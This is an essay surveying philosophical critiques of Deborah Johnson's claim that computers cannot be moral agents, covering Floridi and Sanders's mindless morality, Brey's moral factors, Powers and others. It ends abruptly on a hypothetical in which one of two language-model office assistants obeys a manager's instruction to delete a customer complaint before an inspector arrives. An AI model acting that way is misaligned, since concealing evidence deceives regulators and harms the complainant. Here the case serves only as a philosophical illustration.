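# Criticisms of Deborah G. Johnson's denial of artificial moral agency

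## Johnson's argument that computers are moral entities but not moral agents

Deborah G. Johnson, emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, is one of the founders of computer ethics, which studies how computing affects people and societies. Her 1985 book *Computer Ethics* was the field's first major textbook and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, set the field's research agenda on several topics for more than a decade.

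By the early 2000s, several philosophers were writing about "artificial moral agents", programs or robots that might themselves act rightly or wrongly. Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but are not, and never can be, moral agents on their own.

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be judged right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can be held responsible for them. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, the philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2014) finds three features in the usual definitions: moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect them to keep to moral standards, and they are accountable for their actions. Ordinary adults are moral agents, while young children, animals and machines are not. A moral patient is a being that others can help or harm in a way that matters morally, so a baby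 is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Johnson's term "moral entity" means something that has moral character and belongs in moral evaluation without being a moral agent.

Johnson needs the term "moral entity" because she thinks the debate had forced a bad choice between calling computers moral agents and applying morality only to the people using them. She rejects both options, and did so again in nearly the same words when the paper reappeared as *Computer Systems* (2011), a chapter in a collection on machine ethics.

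### The five conditions of action

Johnson argues from what she calls the traditional account of moral agency, also known as the standard account, in a version she had worked out with the philosopher Thomas Powers. On this account, people are responsible mainly for what they intended to do, and actions differ from other behaviour in how they are caused. All behaviour has a causal explanation, but only actions also have a reason explanation, which cites the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. In Brey's example, John blinks because sand has got into his eye, but he drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrated and believes milk will help.

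Johnson lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action, and so to be a fit object of moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intending to act.
2. There is an outward, bodily event: the agent does something.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
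4. The outward event has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, who can come to harm or benefit from it.

Anyone who wants to count computers as moral agents can then either replace the account with another, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had done in 2004, or accept it and show that computers meet its conditions.

Johnson concedes a good deal to people who take the latter course. A running computer does outward things, such as rearranging the pixels on a screen, making sounds and changing the state of other machines. Its internal states cause these events, and she allows that those states are "rationally directed" at producing them. The effects reach moral patients. Many are harmless, as when a system warms a room by a few degrees, but a signal can also switch off a life-support machine. Johnson acknowledges that all of a computer's states are physical,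 which makes the line between internal and outward ones look arbitrary. She replies that brains and limbs raise the same puzzle, and that it is no worse for machines than for people.

That leaves the internal mental state, and here her denial has two layers. Computers do not have mental states. And even if someone found a way to describe their states as mental, none of those states would be an intending to act, which for Johnson is the mental state that turns beliefs and desires into action and that comes from the agent's freedom. (She has little patience with the suggestion that we might speak of a computer's "mental" states in an extended sense. In her view this only blurs what moral agency is.)

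Johnson thinks other writers had spent too much effort on whether computers have mental states and too little on intending to act. Intending matters more to her because it ties agency to freedom, and she thinks moral responsibility makes no sense without freedom. She finds the same assumption even in utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, since urging people to choose such acts would be pointless if they could not choose.

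Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires. Each believes that a woman named Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants her to stop, and sees a gun within reach. John picks up the gun, aims it at Mary and pulls the trigger, but Jack does not shoot. Johnson says that John, unlike Jack, has the intending to act because he freely chose to pick up the gun and fire.

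The example makes it plausible that beliefs and desires, however complete, do not amount to a decision, so a machine with something like beliefs and desires might still lack what agency requires. It does much less to show where the decision comes from. A determinist, who thinks that prior causes fix everything people do, could agree that John intended to shoot and Jack did not, and attribute the difference to temperament or to how well each man had slept. Johnson admits that freedom of the kind she has in mind is "somewhat mysterious" and replies that morality and accountability make sense only because we have it. Her denial therefore depends on a contested view of free will. She must also address computers that are themselves non-deterministic, and her answer is that we cannot know whether they are so in the way that humans are.

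### What computers do have

Johnson rejects the familiar view that a computer is a neutral tool and that morality concerns only the person using it, although her argument so far resembles that view. She attributes the mistake to the habit of grouping machines with natural objects such as stones and rivers. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes held that both behave from necessity and concluded that neither has any moral character. But a machine, unlike a stone, is designed by people who could have made it differently, and it behaves from necessity only once someone has made it and put it to work.

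Johnson admits that the line between natural and human-made things is not always clear. A hunter who throws a stick as a spear has turned a natural object into a tool, and genetically modified crops are hard to classify. She keeps the distinction because without it we could not separate what people have done to the world from what would have happened regardless, and there would be no point in asking what sort of world we ought to make.

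Johnson says that made things have something stones lack, which she calls the intentionality of artifacts. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being directed at something else, which need not involve intending to do anything. Johnson uses the phrase for the way designers have built an artifact to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs, much as a mathematical function assigns a value to each argument. A search engine, for example, takes the words somebody types and returns a page of results, although its programmers never specified the result for each possible query. This intentionality is inactive until a user supplies some input. When the input comes from another machine, people designed that machine and put it in place for their own purposes.

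Brey objects to an earlier, bolder version of this idea. He reports that Powers and Johnson, in a 2004 text, attributed intentional states to artifacts and called them agents, and that they considered a speed bump a moral agent but a pothole that slowed the same car not an agent at all. Brey replies that the speed bump intends nothing. Designers and traffic controllers intend the cars to slow down, and the bump has only a directedness derived from them. This objection to the 2004 text is fair, but it does little to weaken Johnson's 2006 paper, where she says explicitly that artifacts get their intentionality from their designers and have no mental states.

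Johnson uses this notion to describe how people act with machines. Such action involves a "triad" of designer, artifact and user. The designer has intentions and builds the artifact to behave in a certain way. The user also has intentions and sets the artifact going. The artifact has no intentions, but it contributes its built-in directedness and its power to produce effects, and the user could not have performed the action without it. Johnson compares the artifact to a prosthetic. Moral evaluation can begin with any of the three.

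Johnson tests this on a very simple artifact, a landmine. Soldiers lay the mine during a battle, and many years later a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. Nobody did anything at that moment to make the mine explode, so one might call its behaviour autonomous. One might also put it down to necessity, since the mine had to explode under the child's weight. Johnson sees the attraction of both descriptions but rejects them because each treats the mine as if it were a natural object. "Landmines are far from neutral," she writes. People made the mine able to act independently. Its designers built it to explode under any pressure above a certain level, from any source, and the soldiers chose the field. None of them meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. If a falling rock had killed her, there would be no such explanation.

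She then extends the verdict to computers, including programs that learn as they run, arguing that people who build or launch something they do not fully understand are taking a risk. Reasoning from mines to computers is typical of her. In a long-running dispute with her colleague Walter Maner, who held that computers create wholly new moral problems, she maintained that they give old problems "a new twist", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her 2006 complaint that believers in artificial moral agents make too much of what is distinctive about computers reflects the same view.

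In the 2006 paper, Johnson argues that all three parts of the triad deserve moral evaluation, but she says little about who is to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio are more definite in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), where they call the arrangement "triadic agency" and apply it to the Volkswagen emissions fraud. Software in the company's diesel cars detected official tests and cut emissions until they were over. On the road, emissions reached as much as 40 times the legal threshold. Top management set the goals, engineers wrote the software, and the software manipulated the tests; the fraud required all three. Johnson and Verdicchio grant the software "causal agency", meaning only that it helped to bring about the result. They reserve responsibility for the humans, and disclaim any mysterious metaphysical reason for doing so. In their view, holding people responsible is a way of getting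 them to behave well, so responsibility should fall on those who can make a repetition less likely.

### Why the label matters

Johnson ends the 2006 paper with a similar practical concern. She argues that even if computers have moral character and lack only the intending, it matters whether we call them agents. Attributing independent moral agency to them is dangerous, in her view, because it disconnects what computers do from what people did in making and deploying them. This encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and beyond human control. People who believe this stop looking for the forces that steer development and see little point in intervening. If they keep in mind that computers are human-made, they are more likely to examine designs on moral grounds, and better designs are more likely to follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia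 of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), talk of independent machine agents also leaves it unclear who should deal with a malfunctioning system and who should make amends for the harm it does.

This argument concerns the effects of calling computers agents and is not evidence that they lack agency. Johnson also cites no case in which such talk let a designer escape scrutiny. Similar practical considerations can favor using the word. According to Brey, Powers and Johnson had "practical reasons" for calling artifacts agents in 2004, namely that the word would highlight how much depends on the way people design and use them. Johnson's underlying view changed less than her vocabulary, since she and Powers also insisted then that artifacts do nothing independently of designers and users. If the same concern for good design can support using the word in one paper and avoiding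 it in another, the choice of word probably matters less than whether people pay attention to the designers.

Johnson's position combines three claims that critics can attack separately. The first is that agency requires mental states, including intentions. The second is that machines cannot have the right kind of mental states, now or ever. The third is that we must always judge the behaviour of computers together with the conduct of the people who make and use them. A critic can accept the first claim but expect some future machine to have the required mental states, or hold that agency needs no mind at all and still insist on examining the designers. The third claim depends least on the other two, since nobody thinks a landmine has a mind, and this does not weaken the case for examining the people who built and buried it.

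## Can something without a mind be a moral agent?

Johnson's first claim is that agency requires mental states. Her 2006 paper is partly an answer to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. They had proposed a "mind-less morality" that would allow a program to be a moral agent whether or not it has beliefs, intentions or free will.

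### Mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders think that "agent", like "intelligent" or "alive", has no strict definition that holds at every level of abstraction, so anyone who asks whether something is an agent should fix the level first. They define a level of abstraction as a chosen set of observable features, each with its range of possible values. In their example, three people discuss what is probably a car. A collector mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner, a mechanic the replacement engine, and an economist the price of spare parts. Each uses a different level, and none is mistaken. Floridi and Sanders credit Alan Turing with fixing the level for intelligence when he set up a test by typed conversation instead of giving a definition.

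At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that has an effect on its surroundings, and an earthquake would qualify. To keep earthquakes out, they add three criteria:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which the agent changes state.

"Autonomy" here means much less than it usually does in moral philosophy, since even a swinging pendulum has it. Adaptability is the harder criterion to meet. Floridi and Sanders explain it with Menace, a machine that the AI researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. Each of some 300 boxes represents a position on the board and holds coloured beads that represent possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose Menace's move. The operator removes the beads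 that led to a loss and adds more of the same colours after a draw or a win, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

Floridi and Sanders accept three conclusions about Menace, each at a different level of observation. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not adaptable. Over a whole tournament its play improves, and it meets all three criteria. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the manual finds one fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

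They call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They ask the reader to picture two agents in a hospital, H and W, each of which monitors a patient, revises its decisions and learns from past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a program, but nobody can tell which is which at the chosen level. They argue that we should therefore count both as moral agents.

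They then define good and evil by a threshold. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on a tolerance. An agent is good if the number never exceeds the tolerance and evil if it does.

Suppose a hospital's triage program ranks emergency patients by urgency. The threshold function is the share of patients who are harmed because the program ranked them too low, and the hospital sets the tolerance at 2%. In March, 14 of 1,000 patients are harmed this way, or 1.4%, so the program is good by Floridi and Sanders's definition. The program keeps adjusting its rules to new cases, and in April, 31 of 1,000 patients are harmed, or 3.1%, so it is now evil by the same definition. It is also accountable for the harm, which for Floridi and Sanders means only that it is the source of something morally qualifiable. Responsibility also requires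 the right intentional states, and they agree that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous. The hospital can instead retrain it, disconnect it or delete it.

If the hospital had set the tolerance at 4%, the program would have been good in both months. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people choose the tolerance by ethical judgement, so the program's goodness depends on a moral decision it had no part in. The threshold also ignores motive. A nurse who let 14 patients in 1,000 come to harm out of spite would score 1.4%, the same as the program and as a colleague who made 14 honest mistakes. Floridi and Sanders could reply that spite concerns the nurse's responsibility, which they treat separately, but then "good" and "evil" lose much of their ordinary meaning.

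This is clearer in one of their own examples, in which a commercial game uses something like Menace as the computer opponent. They call the software unethical if it still loses after a reasonable learning period, because the game might then fail in the market. Most people would call such software defective rather than unethical. In *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, the logician Mrinalini Luthra (2018) is sympathetic to the theory but notices a related limit. A spam filter has an obvious threshold, the share of emails it sorts wrongly, but a kitchen robot that cooks, cleans and must avoid killing the pets has so many relevant observables that nobody could easily write down its threshold function.

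Floridi and Sanders have two main arguments for leaving minds out of the definition of a moral agent. One is that we cannot reliably observe anyone's mental states, so an analysis should rest on what we can observe. The other is that we already make moral evaluations without assigning responsibility. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible. Handlers praise search-and-rescue dogs for saving lives, though the dogs are playing a game. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, remains the source of those evils although he tried to avoid them.

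These cases show that being a source of good or harm is different from being to blame, but they don't show that every such source is a moral agent. Johnson can call the rescue dog's effects good and the landmine's effects terrible, and she wants people to redesign or remove harmful machines. Her term "moral entity" already allows for the monitoring and repair that Floridi and Sanders recommend. Their theory adds a distinction between a landmine, which never learns, and a program that does. Johnson doesn't make this distinction, because in her view a program that learns still learns as people programmed it to.

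### Functional morality

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), published the same year as Johnson's paper, the philosopher Colin Allen, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and their co-author Smit make the more modest, practical argument that engineers should try to build machines sensitive to moral considerations. Driverless trains already carried passengers, and an automatic system might one day have to choose between tracks with people on both. Hundreds of engineers, often in separate companies, contribute to a complex machine, so no single person can predict how it will act in a new situation. Because designers therefore cannot settle every moral question in advance, the machine needs some ability to assess its options as they arise.

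Allen and colleagues put off the question of whether such a machine would be a genuine moral agent. They want machines to act "as if they were moral agents", and they say they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They also concede that an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but argue that this does not protect the people who get hurt.

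Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) calls this aim functional morality and places it on a scale that runs from operational morality up to full moral agency. In operational morality, designers and users have settled everything of moral significance, as with a gun that has a childproof safety catch. Only people have full moral agency so far. A machine has functional morality when it can itself assess and respond to moral considerations, whether or not it understands them. A triage program with a fixed rule never to rank chest pain as minor would have operational morality. If it could also detect that its rankings were putting elderly patients at a disadvantage and correct for this, it would have some functional morality.

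Allen thinks moral behaviour involves more than explicit calculation, for both machines and people. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he said that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so moral agents need dispositions to react acceptably without computing them all.

Wallach and Allen's functional morality is a weaker claim than Floridi and Sanders's, although it requires more of the machine. Floridi and Sanders would count an adaptive spam filter as a moral agent because it can harm someone by losing their email, even though nothing in the filter represents harm or fairness. Wallach and Allen would require the machine to register moral considerations of some kind, and even then would not call it a full moral agent.

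Little in this conflicts with Johnson. She noted in 2006 that "artificial moral agent" can mean either an agent comparable to a human being or a machine that performs a task on someone's behalf, with moral consequences. Her argument is against the first. One contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) makes the same point against critics who had listed her among the opponents of building such machines, and doubts that she would object to artificial moral agents in the technical sense. That seems right about the engineering, but she would probably still object to some of the language. Allen and colleagues call the machines they want "self-governing", the sort of word she thinks makes people forget the designers. Whether to build the machines at all is a separate dispute. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, review the arguments on both sides and conclude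 that there are strong reasons to continue responsibly.

### The traffic light and the traffic officer

Johnson agrees with Floridi and Sanders that what people conclude about a computer depends on how they describe it. She goes further and argues that a computer considered as a separate object is already an abstraction, because computers exist only within what she calls socio-technical systems, which combine physical objects with the knowledge, institutions and habits of the people who make and use them. Floridi and Sanders allow that any level of abstraction may be useful for some purpose. Johnson replies that a level is not relevant to whether a machine is a moral agent if it separates the machine's behaviour from its designers, its users and the practices it belongs to.

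Johnson also objects to treating a model of moral reasoning as a real moral agent. A computer can represent moral reasoning, much as it can represent the weather, but people who believe in artificial moral agents hold that the computer is itself a new kind of moral being. She thinks this is tempting because computers, unlike ordinary models, also do things in the world.

Johnson developed both points with the computer scientist Keith Miller in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders. The philosopher Fabio Tollon reports their best-known example in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*. A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same task, and drivers stop for both, but the two are not morally the same. Johnson and Miller conclude that morality does not reduce to function.

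They support this by distinguishing scientific models from operational ones. A scientific model has to match the world, so researchers test it against what happens. An operational model only has to produce a desired result. Tollon's example is a share-trading program, which can make money without reproducing any of a human trader's mental processes. Similarly, even if a triage program's rankings matched those of experienced nurses in 99 cases out of 100, this would not be evidence that it produces them by anything like a nurse's judgement.

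That argument works well against people who infer moral thought from good performance, but less well against Floridi and Sanders, who never said that their agents think. The traffic light is also a weak example, because a light that runs on a timer does not learn from experience and so isn't an agent by their criteria. It would be fairer to compare the officer with an adaptive system that monitors the junction and changes its own timing rules. Most people would still see a moral difference. They could, for example, resent the officer for waving a friend through and demand an explanation. But this difference concerns responsibility, which Floridi and Sanders had already reserved for beings with the right mental states. Whether an entity that cannot be responsible should count as a moral agent remains in dispute.

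Johnson and Miller also argue that the meaning of "artificial agent" is still open, so people can choose how to conceive of such systems, and should choose in a way that keeps technology tethered to human beings. According to Luthra, they borrow the idea of "interpretive flexibility" from the social study of technology, where it means that the purpose and meaning of a new invention stay open until its makers and users settle them. The early bicycle, for example, had a very high wheel, and it took its later form partly because of worries about safety and about whether women could decently ride it. Luthra agrees that technology should stay tethered to human beings but draws the opposite lesson, that treating machines as if they were moral agents helps us see how much human responsibility their design involves. Neither side has evidence about how the term affects engineers or the public.

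### Choosing the level

Johnson and Miller accuse Floridi and Sanders of begging the question. According to *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026), their objection is that morality already belongs to a particular level of abstraction, with its own concepts and standards. Floridi and Sanders assume that the concept of a moral agent can be moved to a more abstract level that leaves out minds, and then conclude that agents at that level do not need minds.

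Floridi and Sanders deny that any level is acceptable as long as it is explicit, because levels can be compared and some serve better than others. In later versions of the theory, Floridi specifies the standards for comparing them, including informativeness, coherence and explanatory power. Floridi and Sanders also require that the level for moral agency include human beings, the standard case of a moral agent. But informativeness depends on what someone wants to know, and many levels include human beings. For example, a level that considers only weight includes both humans and refrigerators and treats them alike. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a chapter in a collection on Floridi's philosophy of technology, concludes that no level is natural and that the one Floridi and Sanders use is too simple to capture morality.

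On Floridi and Sanders's account, Menace stops being an agent when someone looks inside the boxes. They apply the same reasoning to commercial software. Users cannot read the code, so the appropriate level of abstraction is the one that hides it, and at that level the software is an agent. A company could therefore make its triage program a moral agent by keeping the source code secret, and end its agency by publishing the code. Moral agency should not depend on that choice, which would make no difference to the 45 patients harmed in March and April.

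Johnson's choice of level needs a defence too. She excludes levels that separate the machine from its makers because people designed and deployed it. Yet parents and teachers form a child, often deliberately, and we can still consider the grown adult apart from them. She would answer that the adult has freedom and a machine does not. That may be true, but the exclusion then depends on her claim about intending to act and cannot independently support it. She could also have made her point about designers without excluding any level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) adopts Floridi and Sanders's own levels, uses them to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and concludes that designers remain strongly responsible for what their programs do.

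Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, two philosophers at the University of Tehran, side with the standard account. They accuse Floridi of moving from "this system counts as a moral agent at a certain level" to "this system really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind, and they regard levels of abstraction as a tool for organising what we know, which cannot settle what kind of thing something is. Floridi and Sanders could accept the last part. In a companion report, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), they defend levels as an epistemological method, a way of describing things. They also hold that nothing is an agent apart from some level, so they would not claim that a system is "really" an agent independently of any level. This makes their conclusion much less surprising. If a program is a moral agent only relative to a level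 that leaves out minds, Johnson can agree and add that this is not the level at which people ask who did wrong.

The two philosophers' second objection is stronger. Floridi and Sanders set mental states aside because we cannot observe them directly. But we cannot directly observe another person's pain either, and pain matters a great deal in ethics. If a feature is hard to detect, we should look for better evidence of it rather than drop it from the concept of moral agency.

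They also consider the defence that Floridi's critics simply assume the human-centred picture he wants to replace. They answer that the tie between agency and mind comes from analysing what an action is, and they rely on the standard account's distinction between action and mere behaviour. This describes the traditional concept accurately, but it is circular as a reply to someone who proposes changing that concept, because Floridi and Sanders already know that the traditional concept includes minds. Both sides build their conclusion into their choice of level of abstraction or concept, so analysing the word "agent" more closely will not decide between them.

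### Brey's moral factors

Brey proposes judging the two rival concepts of moral agency mainly by their usefulness, which avoids assuming that either is correct. A useful concept brings out what matters about a thing without hiding something else that matters. He finds Floridi and Sanders's proposal to drop responsibility from moral agency unsatisfactory on this basis. The link between moral agency and responsibility is old and strong, and it is useful in practice: we can argue with a moral agent, ask for reasons and appeal to conscience, while we can influence a speed bump only by rebuilding or removing it. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can reason about right and wrong but cannot be responsible.

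He also thinks the traditional view has neglected artifacts, so he proposes a second branch of ethics, "structural ethics", alongside the ethics of individual conduct. Structural ethics studies whole networks of people and things. Anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour is a "moral factor". A factor can be positive or negative, judged by some moral principle, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both intentional, positive factors in safe driving, but only the officer is also a moral agent. This captures the point Johnson and Miller wanted to make with the traffic light, and explains why drivers are right to care how the light works.

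Under Brey's approach, the hospital would list the triage program among the negative factors in April, along with the tolerance the hospital chose, the program's training data and perhaps a shortage of nurses. The hospital could then make whichever change to these factors would prevent the most harm, and ask separately which people were at fault. It could do both without deciding whether the program is an agent.

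Brey's term "moral factor" is broader than Johnson's "moral entity". Brey would count a pothole that happens to slow traffic as an accidental moral factor, whereas Johnson separates natural and accidental things from those people have designed. They also treat unintended harm differently. Brey would class the triage program as an accidental factor in the April injuries, because neither its designers nor the hospital intended them. Johnson would add that the designers and the hospital took a risk by deploying a program whose later behaviour they could not predict. Brey's classification does not by itself identify that risk, which someone investigating the injuries would want to know about.

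## Could a computer have intentions and freedom of its own?

Johnson's second claim is that computers cannot have the mental states that action requires. Her former co-author Powers (2013) disagrees in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*. He keeps the standard account of the conditions of agency, which he and Johnson had worked on together, but argues that some future computers could meet those conditions.

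### A computer's own reasons

Powers thinks the main question is whether something inside the computer counts as its reason for acting and causes what it does. He thinks most writers on the subject have focused on points that don't settle this question. Some emphasize how many important jobs computers now do, and others how closely computers' abilities resemble human ones. He defines a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. As on Johnson's account, a reason consists of mental states, one of which must be an intending.

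Powers's case that a computer could have such reasons starts from materialism, the view that everything about us, including our minds, is physical. If evolution made human beings into moral agents using only matter, then moral agency doesn't require a soul, which engineers couldn't build, and there is no ability that a computer must lack in principle. This is a good reply to anyone who excludes machines just because they are machines, but it does not show that a computer could become an agent by running a program. Stomachs are physical too, but a perfect computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing. A materialist can consistently hold that thinking is like digestion in this respect, or that it is like arithmetic, which computers actually perform.

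Powers must also explain which of a computer's states would be its own. He says that all designed things have external intentionality. The shape of a shovel's handle reflects the human hand, and a warning on a screen is about a fault because people gave the words that meaning. This is close to what Johnson calls the intentionality of artifacts. Internal intentional states belong to the agent itself and can be its reasons, as a person's beliefs and plans can. Powers imagines a computer that kills a man named Jones. If the computer represents where Jones is standing and that he is to be killed, and these representations cause the lethal act, we would be tempted to call it a moral agent, but not if an electrical surge had caused the act.

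The example shows how an action differs from an accident, but not whether the reasons for it are the computer's or someone else's. A guided missile could contain the same representations, and the officer who entered the coordinates would be the one who wanted Jones dead. Powers borrows two more examples from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said that a self-steering vehicle intends to stay on the road and that a chess program intends to beat its opponent. Both programs use internal representations to guide their behavior, but programmers chose their goals, and Powers gives no test for whether a goal has become the program's own. The vehicle and the chess program would probably fail a stricter condition he cites from the philosopher John Haugeland, that a thing has original intentionality only if it can think about matters such as its own thoughts, the thoughts of others, truth and error,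 or norms.

Powers expects critics to object that nobody will ever find a reason among a computer's circuits. He replies that nobody will find one among a person's neurons either. If neuroscientists used a brain scan to explain a man's odd behaviour, they still wouldn't have given his reasons, which consist of beliefs, desires and plans. A harder objection is John Searle's Chinese Room argument that a computer only rearranges symbols by rules and never understands them. Powers replies that he can think of no evidence that could show a computer's states mean nothing to it, and that we know other people's reasons only from what they say, write or otherwise express.

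This puts too much of the burden of proof on the sceptic. Nobody can show that a thermostat's states mean nothing to it, but few people conclude that they might mean something. Our evidence about other people also goes beyond their reports. They have brains like ours and grew up in much the same way, so it is reasonable to think their reports have the same kind of source as ours. We could not assume this about a computer built to produce human-sounding reports.

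Powers admits that it is puzzling how states that programmers put into a computer could become the computer's own reasons. He compares the computer to a child, who gets genes and a good deal of instruction from its parents but still ends up acting for its own reasons. The comparison defeats the simple argument that a thing cannot have its own reasons if other people shaped it. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular computer has its own reasons, because we already know that children come to have theirs.

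### Intentions without consciousness

Powers does not think a moral agent has to be conscious. He says a book has content about the world without being conscious. This is a poor example, since a book means something because people write and read it, which makes its content external by his own distinction.

Semler, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a better argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler lists Johnson among those who seem to presuppose that moral agents must have subjective experience, although Johnson's five conditions do not mention it. Semler points out that someone can believe that Switzerland is a country while thinking about something else, and that having this belief feels like nothing. A teacher can also want a marker for the whiteboard, or intend to raise an arm, without any special feeling. Semler concludes that an entity with no experience could have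 the beliefs, desires and intentions that action requires.

These examples all involve conscious people, and a critic could say that the belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because its owner can bring it to mind. But the critic would then need a new theory of belief. According to Semler, the most popular theories define belief by what it represents, the behaviour that goes with it or its causal role, and none of them requires experience. If that is right, lack of consciousness alone would not prevent a computer from meeting Johnson's first condition, though the computer would still have to meet her demand for freedom.

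Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, published in the same year as Johnson's paper, requires less than Powers or Semler do. He sets three tests for moral agency. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. The only way to explain its behaviour must be to ascribe to it some intention to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. In a revised version of the paper, Sullins gives the example of a robot nurse whose behaviour makes sense only if we suppose it believes it has a duty to its patients. He adds that no such machine was yet available.

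He also says there that the robot's beliefs and intentions need only be apparent. This brings him closer to Floridi and Sanders, who accept mindless agents, than to Powers, who thinks we need a better reason to ascribe intentions to computers than that it helps us interpret them. Requiring only apparent intentions also makes the test for intention depend on who is explaining the robot's behavior. A patient's daughter might be unable to make sense of the robot nurse without talking about what it wants, while an engineer with access to its records could explain its behavior without doing so. Johnson can accept that a robot might pass all three tests and still deny that it intends anything.

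### Two meanings of autonomy

Sullins uses "autonomous" as engineers do, and Johnson later warned against confusing this with the moral sense of the word. Tollon reports that in 2014 Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three things people may mean when they call a machine an agent. They may mean that it helps to cause something, as the system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way does, or that it acts for someone, as a trading website does when it takes over the work of a stockbroker. Johnson and Noorman do not object to either of these uses, but they see a danger in the third, in which people mean that the machine is autonomous.

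In engineering, an autonomous system is one that works without direct human control. In moral philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to choose freely how to act, and Johnson and Noorman argue that rules about how a being ought to behave make no sense if it lacks this capacity. Tollon gives an example that fits their distinction. People program a drone with the location of a target, and from take-off it flies and strikes on its own. The location is wrong, and civilians die. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but the error was human and nobody would hold the drone responsible.

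Tollon nevertheless objects to both uses of the word. He argues against the engineering use by borrowing from Richard Alterman, who argues that a system's intelligence is the joint work of people and machine, because developers prepare the system, run it, find a fault and take it back for repair. Tollon infers that "autonomous" describes nothing real at the level of design, and that Johnson therefore need not worry about confusion. But a word can mislead people even if it describes nothing, and a program that has needed repair may well run unsupervised afterwards.

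His objection to the moral use is more serious. Johnson ties autonomy to choices that prior causes do not determine, which commits her to libertarianism about free will. Libertarians think that people have free will and could not have it if prior causes fixed everything they do. Compatibilists think that people can be free even then. Tollon argues that we would have to settle this dispute before we could use Johnson's idea of autonomy to decide anything about machines. He mentions less demanding ideas, such as acting in line with one's own aims or without coercion, but leaves it to others to develop them.

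Johnson could rightly answer that any theory of responsibility has to assume something about free will, but both main accounts of it cause trouble for her. Nobody knows how to detect libertarian freedom, in people or in machines. If compatibilists are right, we can look for freedom, but machines might turn out to have it. Semler, for example, says that a moral agent must be able to change its decisions when the reasons change. Someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently on learning that one has stolen from the other. A program could in principle do this, and testers could check whether it does. On such a view, Johnson might still be right about the computers of 2006, but she would need another argument to rule out all future ones.

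### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

Johnson's 2006 paper discusses an argument that computers might be free because some of them are non-deterministic. Programs that learn do things their programmers did not foresee, so perhaps they have something like Kant's noumenal realm, the reality beyond experience in which he located human freedom. Johnson first replies that such computers are not free in the way humans are. She then says it may be more accurate that we have "no way of knowing" whether their non-determinism resembles ours in the morally relevant way. She adds that we do know computers and humans have different kinds of bodies. Yet she concludes that computers "can never be" autonomous, independent moral agents.

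The conclusion does not follow, because if we cannot know whether a computer is free, we also cannot know that it isn't. Johnson could say that we should not treat computers as free until we can tell. This is a sensible rule for courts and companies, and it suits her concern that designers should not escape scrutiny, but it concerns what people should do and leaves open what computers are or could become. She could also rely on the word "independent" and say that computers will always depend on the people who make and use them. But then her argument would no longer involve freedom, and Powers could reply again with his example of the child.

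The point about bodies does give Johnson some support. People who believe they are free have some reason to think their neighbours are too, because their neighbours are built like them. They cannot reason this way about a computer. So we can justifiably doubt the freedom of computers more than we doubt each other's, though this falls well short of showing that computers can never be free.

Johnson was more careful in later work. Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?*, quote a passage in which she and Noorman complain that people ask us to imagine future machines that would deserve to count as morally autonomous, when we do not know how such machines would work. Because this argument rests on ignorance, it can support only withholding the title of moral agent for now.

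### Two copies of a language model

A language model shows why randomness alone would not help the case for a computer's freedom. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a company runs two identical copies, A and B, as office assistants, and a manager sends both the same instruction to delete a customer's complaint before an inspector arrives. If the model refuses such requests 70% of the time and obeys 30% of the time, the probability that the two copies act differently is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. This time A refuses and B deletes the complaint.

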